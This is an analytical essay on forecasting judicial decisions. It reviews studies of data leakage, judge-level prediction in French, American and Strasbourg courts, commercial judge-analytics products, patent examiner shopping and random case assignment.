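Leakage happens when the material given to a model already contains the answer. Zambrano gives an example from the Cour de cassation. When that court rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the losing argument with "alors selon le moyen que", and when it overturns a ruling it writes "alors que". Another team's classifier predicted the court's decisions with 98.6 per cent accuracy, but it may have done little more than detect which phrase appeared. The problem is common. Medvedeva and McBride, in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7 per cent actually predicted court decisions.

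Turning the judgments into categories removes phrases of this kind, but not facts that give away the outcome. Llama worked from finished judgments, so an entry such as "the father is a fit parent" may be the judge's own conclusion. A judge explaining why a child should live with the father will also emphasize the father's good points and may leave out the mother's.

An earlier French experiment shows how much a classifier's score can depend on which parts of a ruling it is given. In *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions*, Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues (2023) used 987 appeal rulings on the same subject from the same database, and legal experts labelled every passage by hand. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.54 when given only the facts and the reasons, and 0.96 when given the decision and the first court's judgment.

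Human readers, however, guessed between 89 and 96 per cent of outcomes correctly from the facts and reasons alone, and laypeople did as well as lawyers. Vaudaux and colleagues take this as a sign that the text contains enough information to predict the result. It may equally mean that the reasons still reveal the result to a good reader, and Llama probably processes text more like those readers than like the 2023 classifiers. Zambrano's general model scores around 80. The improvement could come from better-organised facts and ten times as many cases, or from the language model inferring who won and filling in the form to match.

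Zambrano's own tests point towards the more innocent explanation. The general random forest scored almost the same without the facts about the parents' conduct, which are the facts a judge's conclusions are most likely to colour. Its score fell from 0.79 to 0.61 when the parents' requests and the child's wishes were removed. These requests and wishes exist before the ruling, and French civil courts may not go beyond what the parties ask for, so the outcome is fairly predictable when only one parent asks for custody. Still, Llama extracted even the requests from the finished judgment.

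Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured leakage directly in 33,158 claims before British employment tribunals. They used a language model to identify 200 revealing phrases, such as "claimant failed to", among the 5,000 that their prediction model used. A model limited to those 200 had a macro-F1 of 56.1, against 62.3 for the full model, while a model retrained without them scored 61.6. A model can therefore predict nearly as well from leaks alone, but may not need them. The evidence that it may not need them is weaker than it looks, because the language model agreed with a law professor on only 53 per cent of a sample, so other leaks must have remained.

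Leakage probably inflates all of Zambrano's scores more than it widens the gap between the two kinds of model. It could widen the gap a little if a judge describes winning parents in a characteristic way, since the judge's own model could learn that pattern. A clean test would take the same facts from the parents' filings, written before any ruling.

### Whether the study was lawful

Zambrano knew about the ban and designed the study around it. Software separated the part of each judgment that names the judges from the part that contains the outcome. It replaced each name with a seven-letter word, then used the file name to link that word to the outcome. Zambrano maintains that no outcome was ever linked directly to a judge's real identity.

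The judges' identities are poorly hidden. Anyone who has the original files can use the same file names to recover them. Zambrano also publishes each judge's court, first and last year in the data, and number of cases. One judge made 360 of a court's 372 rulings, so anyone who finds out who presided there can identify that judge.

The study looks like an offence under the plain wording of the ban. Zambrano used judges' names to sort rulings by judge, in order to compare the judges and predict their decisions. Replacing the names afterwards doesn't undo that use, and the ban has no exemption for research.

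One defence of the study is that the law is meant to protect judges from pressure, and nobody can put pressure on "Orillon" without first working out who that is. Another is that Zambrano got the rulings through a university subscription, and the ban may cover only decisions that the courts put online. That second argument won't help anyone repeating the study with new cases. According to Vaudaux and colleagues, JURICA is no longer maintained because of the change in open-data policy, so a new study would probably have to use the open data.

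Langford and Madsen asked on Verfassungsblog in 2019 what researchers would have to do to anonymise judges safely, and no French court appears to have answered. It would be safer for the court or publisher to replace judges' names with codes and remove the names of small courts before handing over the rulings, so that the researcher would have no identity data to reuse.

The families in these cases are at risk too. Zambrano promises to release all the data, and the extraction form has a field for each child's first name. Vaudaux and colleagues refused to release their own data because the publisher had left first names and towns in the text.

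### What it takes to build one

The study's tools and data are easy to obtain. Llama is free to download, and Zambrano extracted the outcomes with a prompt of about 1,300 characters. Zambrano chose the classifiers for their simplicity, and they come from common software libraries. Each of the thirteen judges had between 154 and 457 cases, few enough for an AI agent to fetch from the courts' open data and process without much supervision.

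Labelling used to take the most work. Vaudaux and colleagues needed two law professors and two other trained lawyers to label fewer than a thousand judgments, and had time for only one person to label each. Zambrano's law students worked for two weeks under daily supervision. They labelled about 94 per cent of the appeal outcomes correctly, compared with 96 per cent for Llama, and 78 per cent of the first court's decisions, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. Watson and colleagues used DeepSeek, another downloadable model, to label 32,030 claims, and chose it partly because it was cheap.

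They also asked DeepSeek V3.1 to predict outcomes directly. It scored 47, or 54 after seeing five examples, while simple classifiers trained on thousands of claims scored 62. Newer models are much better than V3.1, so the gap may have closed.

Only about one judge in a hundred in Zambrano's data had enough rulings for an individual model. Even for those judges, the gain of 3 to 6 points is small compared with the 18 points the general model lost without the parents' requests and the child's wishes. A parent preparing an appeal already knows most of that information without profiling anyone.

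## How much the judge's name adds to a forecast: American and Strasbourg courts

Zambrano's custody models did a little better when they focused on one judge, but siblings in the data may explain some of the gain, and nobody knows how the French courts assigned the cases. American federal courts provide a better test because they publish judges' names and assign cases at random.

### Citations as a stand-in for a judge's leanings

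Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, assembled 112,312 civil suits that 2,394 judges decided in the federal district courts, the trial courts, between 1880 and 2018. They first checked whether courts assign cases to judges at random. In Minnesota, for example, software draws from a virtual deck of cards with a judge's name on each. For 18,355 combinations of judge, decade and type of case, Mahari and Lera compared the cases the judge received with the mix in the same region. Fewer than 1 per cent of the combinations differed by more than chance would explain, so the assignment looks random.

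Plaintiffs won about 25 per cent of the suits. One judge sided with them in 107 cases out of 158, another in 20 out of 330. Nearly 40 per cent of judges had a plaintiff win rate that differed significantly from 25 per cent, when chance alone would produce about 10 per cent. This doesn't mean that 40 per cent of judges are biased, because the 25 per cent is an average over more than a century, every region and every kind of suit. Plaintiffs' win rates have fallen over time for nearly all kinds of suit, so a judge from the 1950s may look generous only because judges in general were more generous then.

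American judges justify rulings by citing earlier decisions, and they have about 1.7 million to choose from. To isolate the judge's effect, Mahari and Lera used these citations to measure each judge's leanings. For the first tenth of each judge's cases, they counted how often the judge cited the most popular decisions of the time. They compressed these counts, which covered 2,403 decisions, into 30 numbers, so that judges with similar citation habits got similar numbers. They then set the early cases aside and trained a classifier to predict who won the later ones from the 30 numbers, the date and the region.

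The citation patterns make some legal sense. Judges who often cited two 1986 Supreme Court decisions that help defendants end a case early tended to have low plaintiff win rates, while judges who often cited a 1975 decision that helps employees claim back pay tended to have high ones.

Mahari and Lera balanced the test cases so that plaintiffs had won exactly half, so a coin toss would score 50 per cent. The classifier scored above 65 per cent on the cases where it was most confident. A version that used biographical facts instead of citations did about as well. Those facts included the judge's gender, workload and appointing president, but the judge's past win rate was among the most useful. A count of past rulings, which any clerk could make, may therefore capture much of the same information as the citations.

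A litigant can't use the 65 per cent directly, because real cases are not evenly split between wins and losses. Suppose the classifier is right 65 per cent of the time both for suits that plaintiffs win and for suits that they lose. Out of 100 ordinary suits, plaintiffs win 25, and the classifier correctly labels about 16 of them as wins. It also wrongly labels about 26 of the other 75 as wins. Only 16 of its 42 predicted wins are real, so a predicted win raises the plaintiff's estimated chance from 25 to 38 per cent, and the plaintiff will still probably lose. A predicted loss lowers the estimated chance to 15 per cent.

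Mahari and Lera also tested whether individual judges were predictable, using the 224 judges with enough test cases. The classifier did significantly better than a coin toss for 22 of them and significantly worse for two, while chance alone would give about 11 of each. After correcting for the number of tests, they still found 6 to 8 per cent of judges predictable. They infer that around 50 sitting federal judges may routinely rely on factors outside the case.

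The test doesn't fully support that claim. A judge's 30 numbers are the same in every later case, and each judge's test set contained equal numbers of wins and losses. A classifier with only those numbers would therefore give the same answer for all of that judge's cases and be right exactly half the time. Any accuracy above half has to come from what differs between one judge's cases, mainly the date and the type of suit. Some judges may favour plaintiffs in injury cases but not in civil rights cases, and then the profile does help. But a judge who sat for thirty years while plaintiffs' chances declined would also look predictable, even without any unusual leaning. The overall result is better supported than the count of judges, because the 30 numbers vary from one judge to the next.

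A judge's leaning also may not mean that something has gone wrong. If 10 per cent of cases are hard, a judge who resolves them all for plaintiffs and a colleague who resolves them all for defendants will have plaintiff win rates 10 points apart, even if both decide every easy case correctly. Mahari and Lera argue that a judge who keeps favouring one side must be doing so in easy cases too, because many jurists consider at least 90 per cent of cases easy and the lottery spreads the hard ones evenly. But only gaps much larger than 10 points, between judges of the same court and period, are hard to defend.

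### A formula for each magistrate

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about individuals. The researchers, mostly at Duke University, studied bail hearings for people accused of minor crimes in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. At these hearings, a magistrate either releases the person on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or requires a bond backed by money. The data cover 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 and 21 magistrates, whom the paper identifies only by number. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of cases.

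Manchanda and colleagues used software to find, for each magistrate, all the short decision trees that fitted the rulings about equally well. They removed the cases that every one of these trees got wrong, about 18 per cent of the total, and called them unexplainable. They then fitted a new tree to the remaining cases, with at most five levels of questions about factors such as age, earlier warrants and new offences while on release. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions. They conclude that these magistrates mostly behave like simple algorithms.

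Removing the cases that the trees get wrong is bound to raise their scores. For Judge 4, the best tree matched 66 per cent of rulings before the removal and 92 per cent after it. Manchanda and colleagues defend the removal on the grounds that the unexplainable cases are noise. They read 100 of them and traced every one to a form error, information from another county, or details missing from the data. But the missing details sometimes decided the outcome. Two family assault cases that looked alike in the data ended differently because one assault was much more violent. A defendant can't know beforehand whether their case will be unexplainable, so the scores from before the removal are the relevant ones. They range from 61 to 99 per cent, with a median of 78.

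Always guessing "refused" would be right 82.5 per cent of the time overall. The comparison is a little unfair because the trees had to give releases as much weight as refusals, rather than maximise plain accuracy. However, Manchanda and colleagues describe no test on cases held back from the fitting, so the 78 per cent probably overstates the trees' accuracy.

The study is more informative about differences between magistrates. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. They call the second figure close to random guessing, but chance agreement would be near 50 per cent only if the matched cases had a much more even mix of outcomes than the data as a whole. Two cases picked at random from all the data would have the same outcome about 71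 per cent of the time, because most outcomes are refusals. The gap between 76 and 55 per cent suggests that the magistrate matters, but some of it may just reflect that some magistrates refuse more often than others.

The trees can also show where two magistrates differ. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions in 94 per cent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. The two magistrates never ruled on the same hearing, so this is a disagreement between formulas. As with Zambrano's comparisons, each formula has an advantage on the cases it was fitted to.

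The magistrates also received slightly different cases. A classifier given only the details of a case could identify the magistrate 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent by chance. A magistrate's name therefore carries some information about the defendants as well.

### Forecasts made while the case is still open

Both studies leave out something a litigant needs. Mahari and Lera discarded settlements and determined who won by running software over finished opinions. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast cases from a litigant's position, making a new forecast at every filing using only what was on the record by then. They used 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states, training the model on the earliest 80 per cent and testing it on the latest 20 per cent. The model predicted whether each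 case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement.

The model was right for 61 per cent of the test documents. Always guessing "settlement" would have been right for 45 per cent. A simpler model, given only basic facts such as the type of case, the parties and the rulings on motions so far, was right for 58 per cent. Adding the full text of the filings, the outcomes of similar earlier cases and the records of the judge and law firms raised accuracy by three percentage points in total.

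Most of the full model's information came from the case itself. Its five most influential inputs all recorded how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases. Lera and colleagues found that information about judges and law firms added comparatively little once the model had the record and those earlier cases.

This does not prove that judges hardly matter. The model had very little information about the judge, essentially the plaintiff win rate in that judge's earlier similar cases. Some of the judge's influence was also already in the case record. If a judge has refused to dismiss a claim, for example, the refusal is one of the basic facts, and the model can use it without the judge's name. Lera and colleagues make a similar point themselves.

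The extra information also helped least in the cases that were hardest to predict, where a litigant might be most tempted to study the judge. In the least predictable fifteenth of the test documents, the simple and full models disagreed on 45 per cent of documents and were right about equally often, so a litigant would have gained nothing on average from the full model. In the most predictable fifteenth, the models rarely disagreed, and when they did the full model was right 90 per cent of the time.

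Another limit on the accuracy is that parties often settle privately and drop the suit, and Lera and colleagues had to count such cases as losses for the plaintiff. Some forecasts scored as wrong may therefore have been right, and vice versa.

### Older forecasts

The judge played a larger role in the earlier studies, partly because they used less information about the case. Chen describes forecasts for about half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges. The judges granted roughly 35 per cent of claims, so always guessing "refused" would be right about 65 per cent of the time.

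| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "refused") | about 65% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and opening date | 78% |
| Everything known when the case ended | 82% |

The judge's name thus added about 6 points to the blind guess. The table doesn't show how much it would have added to a model that already had the nationality, which would be more useful for an applicant to know.

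The average also hides large differences in how much the name helps. In a court where every judge grants 35 per cent of claims, the name adds nothing. If half the judges grant 5 per cent and half grant 65 per cent, the overall rate is still 35 per cent, but someone who knows the name can guess "refused" for the first group and "granted" for the second and be right 80 per cent of the time. Real asylum courts are somewhere in between. Chen found that judges with very low or very high grant rates were the most predictable, and that some almost always ruled the same way. For an applicant assigned to one of those judges, the name adds far more than 6 points.

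World events can still make a forecast inaccurate. Chen describes another asylum model, trained each time on cases up to the end of the previous year, that performed badly in the mid-2000s. About 40 per cent of its errors were in cases brought by Congolese applicants in one city's court in a single year.

Forecasting has a longer history at the US Supreme Court. Legal Futures' *The robot judge* reports that a statistical model from 2004 predicted 75 per cent of the court's decisions, against 59 per cent for leading academics. The court chooses most of its own cases and usually reverses the lower court, so a fair base rate would be well above half. *DRAssist* (2025) cites a later model by Guimera and Sales-Pardo that predicted 83 per cent of individual justices' votes correctly without considering what the cases were about. But that model needed the other eight justices' votes in the same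 case, so it shows how closely the justices' votes are related and can't help a lawyer who has to file a brief before anyone has voted.

In the purest test of names, researchers gave a classifier only the surnames of the judges in each case at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It predicted with an average accuracy of about 65 per cent whether the court would find a violation. The same kind of software reached 75 per cent when given the text of the case instead, but only 58 to 68 per cent when it had to use earlier cases to predict later ones.

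A score of 65 per cent from names alone beats a coin toss but would be poor on the court's real caseload. Commenting on an earlier version of the work, Chen (2018) pointed out in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion* that always guessing "violation" would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

The surnames also contain information besides the judges' leanings. The judge from the accused country always sits on the case, at least in the seven-member chambers and the Grand Chamber that decide on the merits, so a list of names usually shows which country is the defendant. Judges serve nine-year terms, so the list also shows roughly when the court decided. If the court finds against some countries more often than others, a classifier can predict outcomes well from the names even if every judge votes the same way.

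### Language models in a judge's place

All of these systems needed thousands of past cases. A language model can attempt the same task from a short description of one judge. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models first read a justice's earlier opinions and rated them on fourteen scales, such as whether the justice follows the wording of a law or its purpose. They then predicted that justice's answer to a yes-or-no legal question in a new case, using the average ratings and the facts of the case but not the justice's name.

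Because the two opinions in each case gave opposite answers, a model with no information about the justice would score exactly 50 per cent. With the ratings, the models averaged 62 per cent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71 per cent. Leaving out the scale that measures whether a justice is politically conservative or liberal lowered scores by less than two points, so the models were not relying on politics alone.

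However, the models had probably seen these cases before. Without any ratings, they gave the Supreme Court's actual answer 91 per cent of the time, while always choosing the more common answer would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the result. Memory also explains why the models did worse than a coin toss on justices who dissented, getting 41 per cent of them right, compared with 83 per cent of those who wrote for the majority.

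In a future case, the models would have no result to remember. Their forecasts might improve, since memory pulled them towards the majority's answer even when they were predicting a dissenter. The forecasts might also get worse, because in past cases a model may have recognised a justice from the ratings and remembered who dissented. Zheng and colleagues accept that withholding the name doesn't rule this out. Testing the models on cases decided after their training would show whether the forecasts get better or worse.

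The choice of cases also makes the judge look important. Every case in the test split the court, so the justices' approaches led to different answers. In a unanimous case, a profile of one justice would add nothing to a forecast for the whole court.

In a moot court, lawyers rehearse an argument in front of people playing the judges. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes rehearsals in which a language model plays a named Supreme Court justice and predicts what that justice would say next. One version is an agent that can take several steps before it answers. To test realism, the developers wrote remarks in which the lawyer was rude, tried to provoke the justice or suddenly switched sides, and checked whether the simulated justice reacted appropriately.

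Rehearsing with a simulated justice helps lawyers tailor their arguments, and law firms already rehearse with colleagues. The simulation can produce good questions even if it doesn't predict the real justice's vote. The risk is that a lawyer or an AI agent tries hundreds of approaches on it and picks whichever wins. With a poor simulation, this will find the simulation's quirks instead of the justice's, and even with a good one, the result still has to go into a brief that the other side can answer.

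### Hunger, football and the weather

Forecasting how a judge leans is different from claiming that the judge has lapses someone could exploit. The best-known claim of that kind comes from a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings by eight judges. At the start of a session, about 65 per cent of rulings favoured the prisoner. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65 per cent after the judges had stopped for food. The obvious way to exploit this pattern was to get a hearing just after a meal.

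Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole at any time of day. In 2016 Glöckner used simulations to show that a similar drop could arise if favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect. Mahari and Lera still list food breaks among the influences on judges, but they note that critics have faulted the methods of some earlier studies.

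This dispute matters more to someone who wants to exploit the pattern than to someone who wants to predict a ruling. If late cases usually lose because prisoners without lawyers are heard last, and not because the judge is hungry, a late slot still predicts a loss. But moving one of those prisoners to an earlier slot would not help, because the prisoner would still have no lawyer. Exploiting a pattern requires knowing its cause, which most of the studies in this field do not establish.

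The pattern may not carry over to other courts either. In Chen's asylum data, judges were more lenient before lunch and towards the end of the day, so an applicant who had read about the parole judges and asked for a hearing after lunch would have picked a less favourable time. Chen's figures are simple averages, so the order of cases may be distorting them too.

The evidence for an effect of weather is weaker. Chen cites work by Heyes and Saberian, who found that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, later reanalysed the data and found coding errors. When he corrected them and extended the period to three decades, the effect disappeared. The football effect that Chen reports comes from a larger sample than the Louisiana study that inspired it, but it still depends on finding a small difference among many possible ones.

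An effect that is real on average may still be useless to a litigant facing one judge. Suppose ten judges are on average 4 points more generous after the local team wins. All ten might shift by 4 points, one might shift by 40 while the others don't change, or seven might become more generous and three less so. A litigant can't tell from the average which kind of judge they have, and the parole study's roughly 140 rulings per judge are too few to show it. The court also normally sets the timetable, so a litigant who did find a favorable hour would need a pretext to get a hearing then.

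### What this means for one case

A person with one case should start with how similar cases ended, because that was the strongest predictor in the only study here that forecast ordinary lawsuits while they were still open. The judge's name is worth considering mainly when the judge has a long record on the same question and rules very differently from colleagues who receive the same mix of cases. If our tenant's judge had refused 190 of 200 late answers while other judges in the building refused half, the tenant would have good reason to look for a lawyer or negotiate. The name would be of little help if the judge had refused 110 of the 200.

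None of these scores measures what would change a judge's mind. A model may correctly predict that a judge will refuse without showing which argument, let alone which threat or favour, would produce a different ruling. Zheng and colleagues' ratings come closest, and they lead to advice such as "argue from the wording of the law", which a lawyer can follow openly.

Poor forecasts can still do harm. A judge labelled as hostile to tenants can receive threats whether or not the label is accurate, and a litigant can give up a good case because of a forecast that is barely more accurate than the base rate. Anyone who publishes or sells an accuracy figure for judge-level predictions should therefore also state how accurate the same model is without the judge's name.

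## Commercial products that score judges and patent examiners

Pre/Dicta, a company in New York, sells forecasts of how named American federal judges will rule. When it launched in July 2022, it claimed to be 86.7 per cent accurate, according to LawSites' *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022), and it has since claimed 85 or 86 per cent. The figure applies to motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to throw out a lawsuit before the two sides exchange evidence.

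### A forecast from a case number

A lawyer types in a case number, and the software looks up the judge, the parties, their lawyers and the general type of suit. It then shows the chance that the judge will grant the motion and how long the ruling will probably take. In a demonstration for LawSites, it predicted a 93 per cent chance and 299 days. The software doesn't read the complaint. Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* quotes its founder, Dan Rabinowitz: "We don't look at the law or the facts." His reasons were that judges write opinions in fewer than 2 per cent of cases and that newly appointed judges often have no record to study.

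The software relies instead on around 120 facts about the people involved. For judges, these include law school, net worth, earlier jobs and political affiliation. *Extraordinary AI Technology Predicts Outcome of Motions with 85% Accuracy*, from Law, disrupted, also lists gender and ethnicity. For the parties and their lawyers, the facts include whether the defendant is a large company and what type of law firm each side has hired. Rabinowitz declined to give LawSites the full list. During the demonstration, one on-screen explanation was that female judges are more likely to grant the motion when the plaintiff's lawyer comes from a small specialist firm.

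Rabinowitz's claim to ignore the facts is a little too strong, because the type of suit and the choice of lawyer can indicate the merits. If leading firms turn away weak claims, plaintiffs they represent will tend to have better cases, and the software can learn this pattern without reading the cases.

This matters for a feature Pre/Dicta added in 2025. LawSites reported that users can now swap one law firm for another and see how the forecast changes. If the second firm wins more often because it picks stronger cases, hiring it won't make a client's case any stronger, but the client might still conclude from the forecast that it would improve the odds.

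The 2025 update also extended the forecasts to appeals. From the day someone files a case, the software estimates whether the losing side will appeal and whether the higher court will reverse the decision. Another new feature finds similar cases that succeeded and lets users download the filings, which directly helps them tailor their own.

The biographical forecasts are harder to use in an argument. No lawyer can write in a brief that the judge should grant the motion because she is a woman and the other side hired a boutique firm. A user who believes the forecast can still settle, change lawyers or try to get a different judge. The judge's net worth is also hard to use in an argument, and it isn't official conduct.

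### What 85 per cent is worth

Pre/Dicta has published very little evidence for its accuracy. Its launch announcement, *How Will a Federal Judge Rule on Your Motion to Dismiss?*, calls its accuracy figure "verified" without explaining who verified it or how. Dewey B Strategic, a law librarian's blog, reports that the company trained the software on more than 50,000 motions. StayModern's *Pre/Dicta*, an unsigned product review, reports that the company tested it on 50,000 motions kept out of the training data. These may be two accounts of the same fact, but only the second describes an out-of-sample test. StayModern found no independent check of the result.

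The figure also needs a base rate for comparison. Axios reports that judges appointed by Democrats dismiss suits against corporations 59 per cent of the time, and those appointed by Republicans 58 per cent. Someone who always guessed "dismissed" would therefore be right in almost six out of ten such cases. If Pre/Dicta's test had a similar mix of outcomes, 86 per cent would be a large improvement over that.

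A tougher comparison is with a simple table of each judge's past rulings. Suppose one judge denies 75 per cent of motions and another, with the same workload, grants 75 per cent. Half of the motions before them succeed, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 85 per cent accuracy against a base rate of 50. But anyone who looked up the two judges' grant rates could predict 75 per cent of the rulings correctly, so the product adds ten percentage points.

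By Rabinowitz's own figures, a judge's past rulings seem to add little to the software's accuracy. He told LawSites that accuracy drops by only three points for new judges, and told Axios that it was 81 per cent for new judges and 86 per cent overall. If those figures are right, years of rulings add about 3 to 5 points once the software has the judge's biography and the details of the case, which is close to the gain in the French custody study. The comparison between new judges and all judges is rough, because new judges may hear different cases.

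Pre/Dicta's launch announcement included much bolder forecasts about a California lawsuit against Elon Musk over tweets about buying Twitter. The company gave Musk a 97 per cent chance of dismissal before Judge Michael Fitzgerald and a 9 per cent chance before Judge Cormac Carney, although both judges denied 55 per cent of motions to dismiss in securities cases. The lawsuit can't test both forecasts, since only one of the judges could hear it. A proper test would collect all the motions with forecasts near 97 per cent and check whether about 97 in 100 succeeded. The announcement doesn't give that count, and the accuracy figure can't replace it, because a 97 per cent forecast and a 55 per cent forecast both count simply as "granted".

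It is also unclear how much better the software predicts outcomes than an experienced lawyer does. Rabinowitz says no attorney could match its accuracy on new judges. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge, told Axios that people who know their local judges can probably predict outcomes "well over 50%" of the time. Nobody seems to have tested the software and lawyers on the same motions.

### Twelve out of twenty

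Many rival products simply show how often a judge has granted a type of motion. If a judge has granted 12 out of 20, the screen will show 60 per cent, but the judge's underlying rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, 0.6, n is the number of rulings, 20, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The range is about 39 to 78 per cent, so the judge may refuse most such motions or grant more than three quarters of them. A colleague who had granted 8 out of 20 would have a range of about 22 to 61 per cent. The two judges would look very different on the screen, but the gap could easily be due to chance. An analyst would need around 370 rulings to narrow the range to about five points either side of 60 per cent.

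Few judges have ruled on one question often enough to give a precise estimate of how they rule. Ezel's *Matthew Joseph Kacsmaryk*, a commercial profile of a federal judge in Texas, draws on 33 signed orders. Even if all 33 were rulings on the same kind of motion and the judge had granted 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his grant rate would be about 44 to 75 per cent. The profile is more useful for its links to each order and its list of the judge's published rules, such as the requirement to email a proposed order with every motion, because a lawyer can rely on these without any statistics.

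Splitting a judge's record into finer categories makes the problem worse. Legaltech Hub's *PreDicta by Pre/Dicta* advertises that the software can identify a judge who favours defendants on motions to dismiss but plaintiffs on class certification, the decision to let one lawsuit represent many people. A judge may have made few or no class certification rulings.

Pre/Dicta borrows rulings from similar judges, whom Rabinowitz calls doppelgangers. The company claims to predict rulings on motions to dismiss, but for class certification and three other types of motion it added in 2023, it only showed what had happened in "like cases for like judges", according to LawSites' *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023). Pre/Dicta's own announcement (2023) gave the 85 per cent figure only for motions to dismiss.

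Borrowing other people's decisions makes the sample bigger, but as with the football results, an average over many judges can be wrong about the one in question. It also means judging an official by the habits of people with a similar background, and most courts would not accept such habits as evidence against anyone else.

### Rival databases and missing cases

The clearest independent test of rival products measured whether they could count cases correctly. Twenty-seven law librarians put 16 questions to seven products that analyse federal court records in 2019, and updated the work in 2020. One question was how many patent cases the law firm Irell & Manella had brought or defended before Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware since 2007. ABA Journal's *Not all litigation analytics products are created equal* reports that Bloomberg Law found none, Monitor Suite 5, Docket Alarm 6, Westlaw Edge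 11, Lex Machina 13 and Docket Navigator 14. Westlaw Edge found its 11 only when the librarians searched for the court first, and found none when they started with the firm and the judge.

Part of the trouble is the price of PACER, the federal courts' paid records system. The head of one vendor estimated that buying everything in it would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, so companies buy what they can afford. Lawyers have to describe each new suit with a single code, so a patent claim inside a contract dispute may never be recorded as a patent case. Misspelt names and lawyers who change firms cause further errors.

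The products have changed since 2020, and the librarians tested records rather than forecasts, but a forecast trained on incomplete records can inherit the gaps. The gaps are probably worse for state courts. Judge Schlegel, in *From War Stories to Judge Analytics*, points out that many state rulings exist only in a brief minute entry, a scanned document or the memory of local lawyers. Our tenant's housing court is a state court, and Pre/Dicta covers only federal cases and California.

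### Patent examiners

Companies also sell the records of patent examiners, the officials who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Borella (2024), writing about American examiners with unusually low grant rates, notes that applicants can now easily get statistics on individual examiners. Borella says patent lawyers generally accept that the examiner can matter as much as the application.

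Some of the variation in grant rates comes from the inventions, because examiners specialise. But IPWatchdog's *Visualizing Outcome Inconsistency* (2018) shows that grant rates also differed between two groups of examiners who handled similar technology. *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* finds that more experienced examiners grant more patents, as do those who cite less prior art (earlier inventions and publications). The second pattern is worrying because a high grant rate may be a sign that an examiner searched less thoroughly and so found fewer grounds for refusal.

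Differences between patent examiners have effects long after the examination ends. Feng and Jaravel (2020), in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, found that these differences had large effects on a patent's value and on litigation. Patent assertion entities, companies that make money by enforcing patents they have bought, overwhelmingly purchased patents that lenient examiners had granted. Leniency therefore also harms businesses that these companies later sue, which had no part in the original application.

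Applicants try to influence who examines their invention, partly through how they word the application. The patent office allocates applications largely by technology, so the wording can affect which unit receives them. A tool for booking hospital beds might go to one unit if the text stresses the business process and to another if it stresses the computer network. Emphasising a real feature of an invention is legitimate, though an applicant can do it purely to avoid a strict unit.

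A less obvious method is to time citations, because the patents that an applicant cites influence which examiner gets the application. Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, found that firms tend to cite patents handled by lenient examiners in their first list, before the office has chosen an examiner. They tend to save patents handled by tough examiners for a later list, which arrives too late to affect the choice. An applicant who still gets a tough examiner can appeal, or file a continuation (a follow-up application) and hope for a different examiner.

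An opposing party in court might object to manoeuvres like these, but patent examination normally has none, so the office has to notice them itself. Barber and Diestre warn that weaker patents accumulate in fields where patents are rarely challenged. They look for a remedy in the office's procedures, which make the manoeuvres possible. Hiding examiners' grant rates would be less effective, since experienced firms already know which examiners are strict.

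### When the parties can pick the judge

The same reasoning applies to courts. Suppose a court has twelve judges. One sides with plaintiffs in 70 per cent of certain cases, and the other eleven each do so in 40 per cent. A plaintiff who can file directly with the first judge has a 70 per cent chance of winning, compared with 42.5 per cent if the court assigns a judge at random. A profile of the judges is equally accurate either way, but random assignment removes nearly all of its value for choosing a judge.

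A federal court in western Texas tried this. Until July 2022, anyone who filed a patent case in its Waco division got Judge Alan Albright. The chief judge then ordered that these cases be assigned to judges at random, which cut the chance of getting Albright to about 1 in 12, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Chief Judge of the Western District of Texas Ends Automatic Assignment*. Of the first four patent cases under the order, two went to a judge who had never handled a patent case in nearly 20 years on the bench.

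Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reports that plaintiffs then moved to another Texas court and flooded it with cases, and that Albright was stepping down. A month later, Scherer (2026) reported in *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* that a new assignment order had made Judge David Counts in Midland-Odessa a predictable choice. Random assignment worked in Waco, but it has to cover every court that a plaintiff could use instead.

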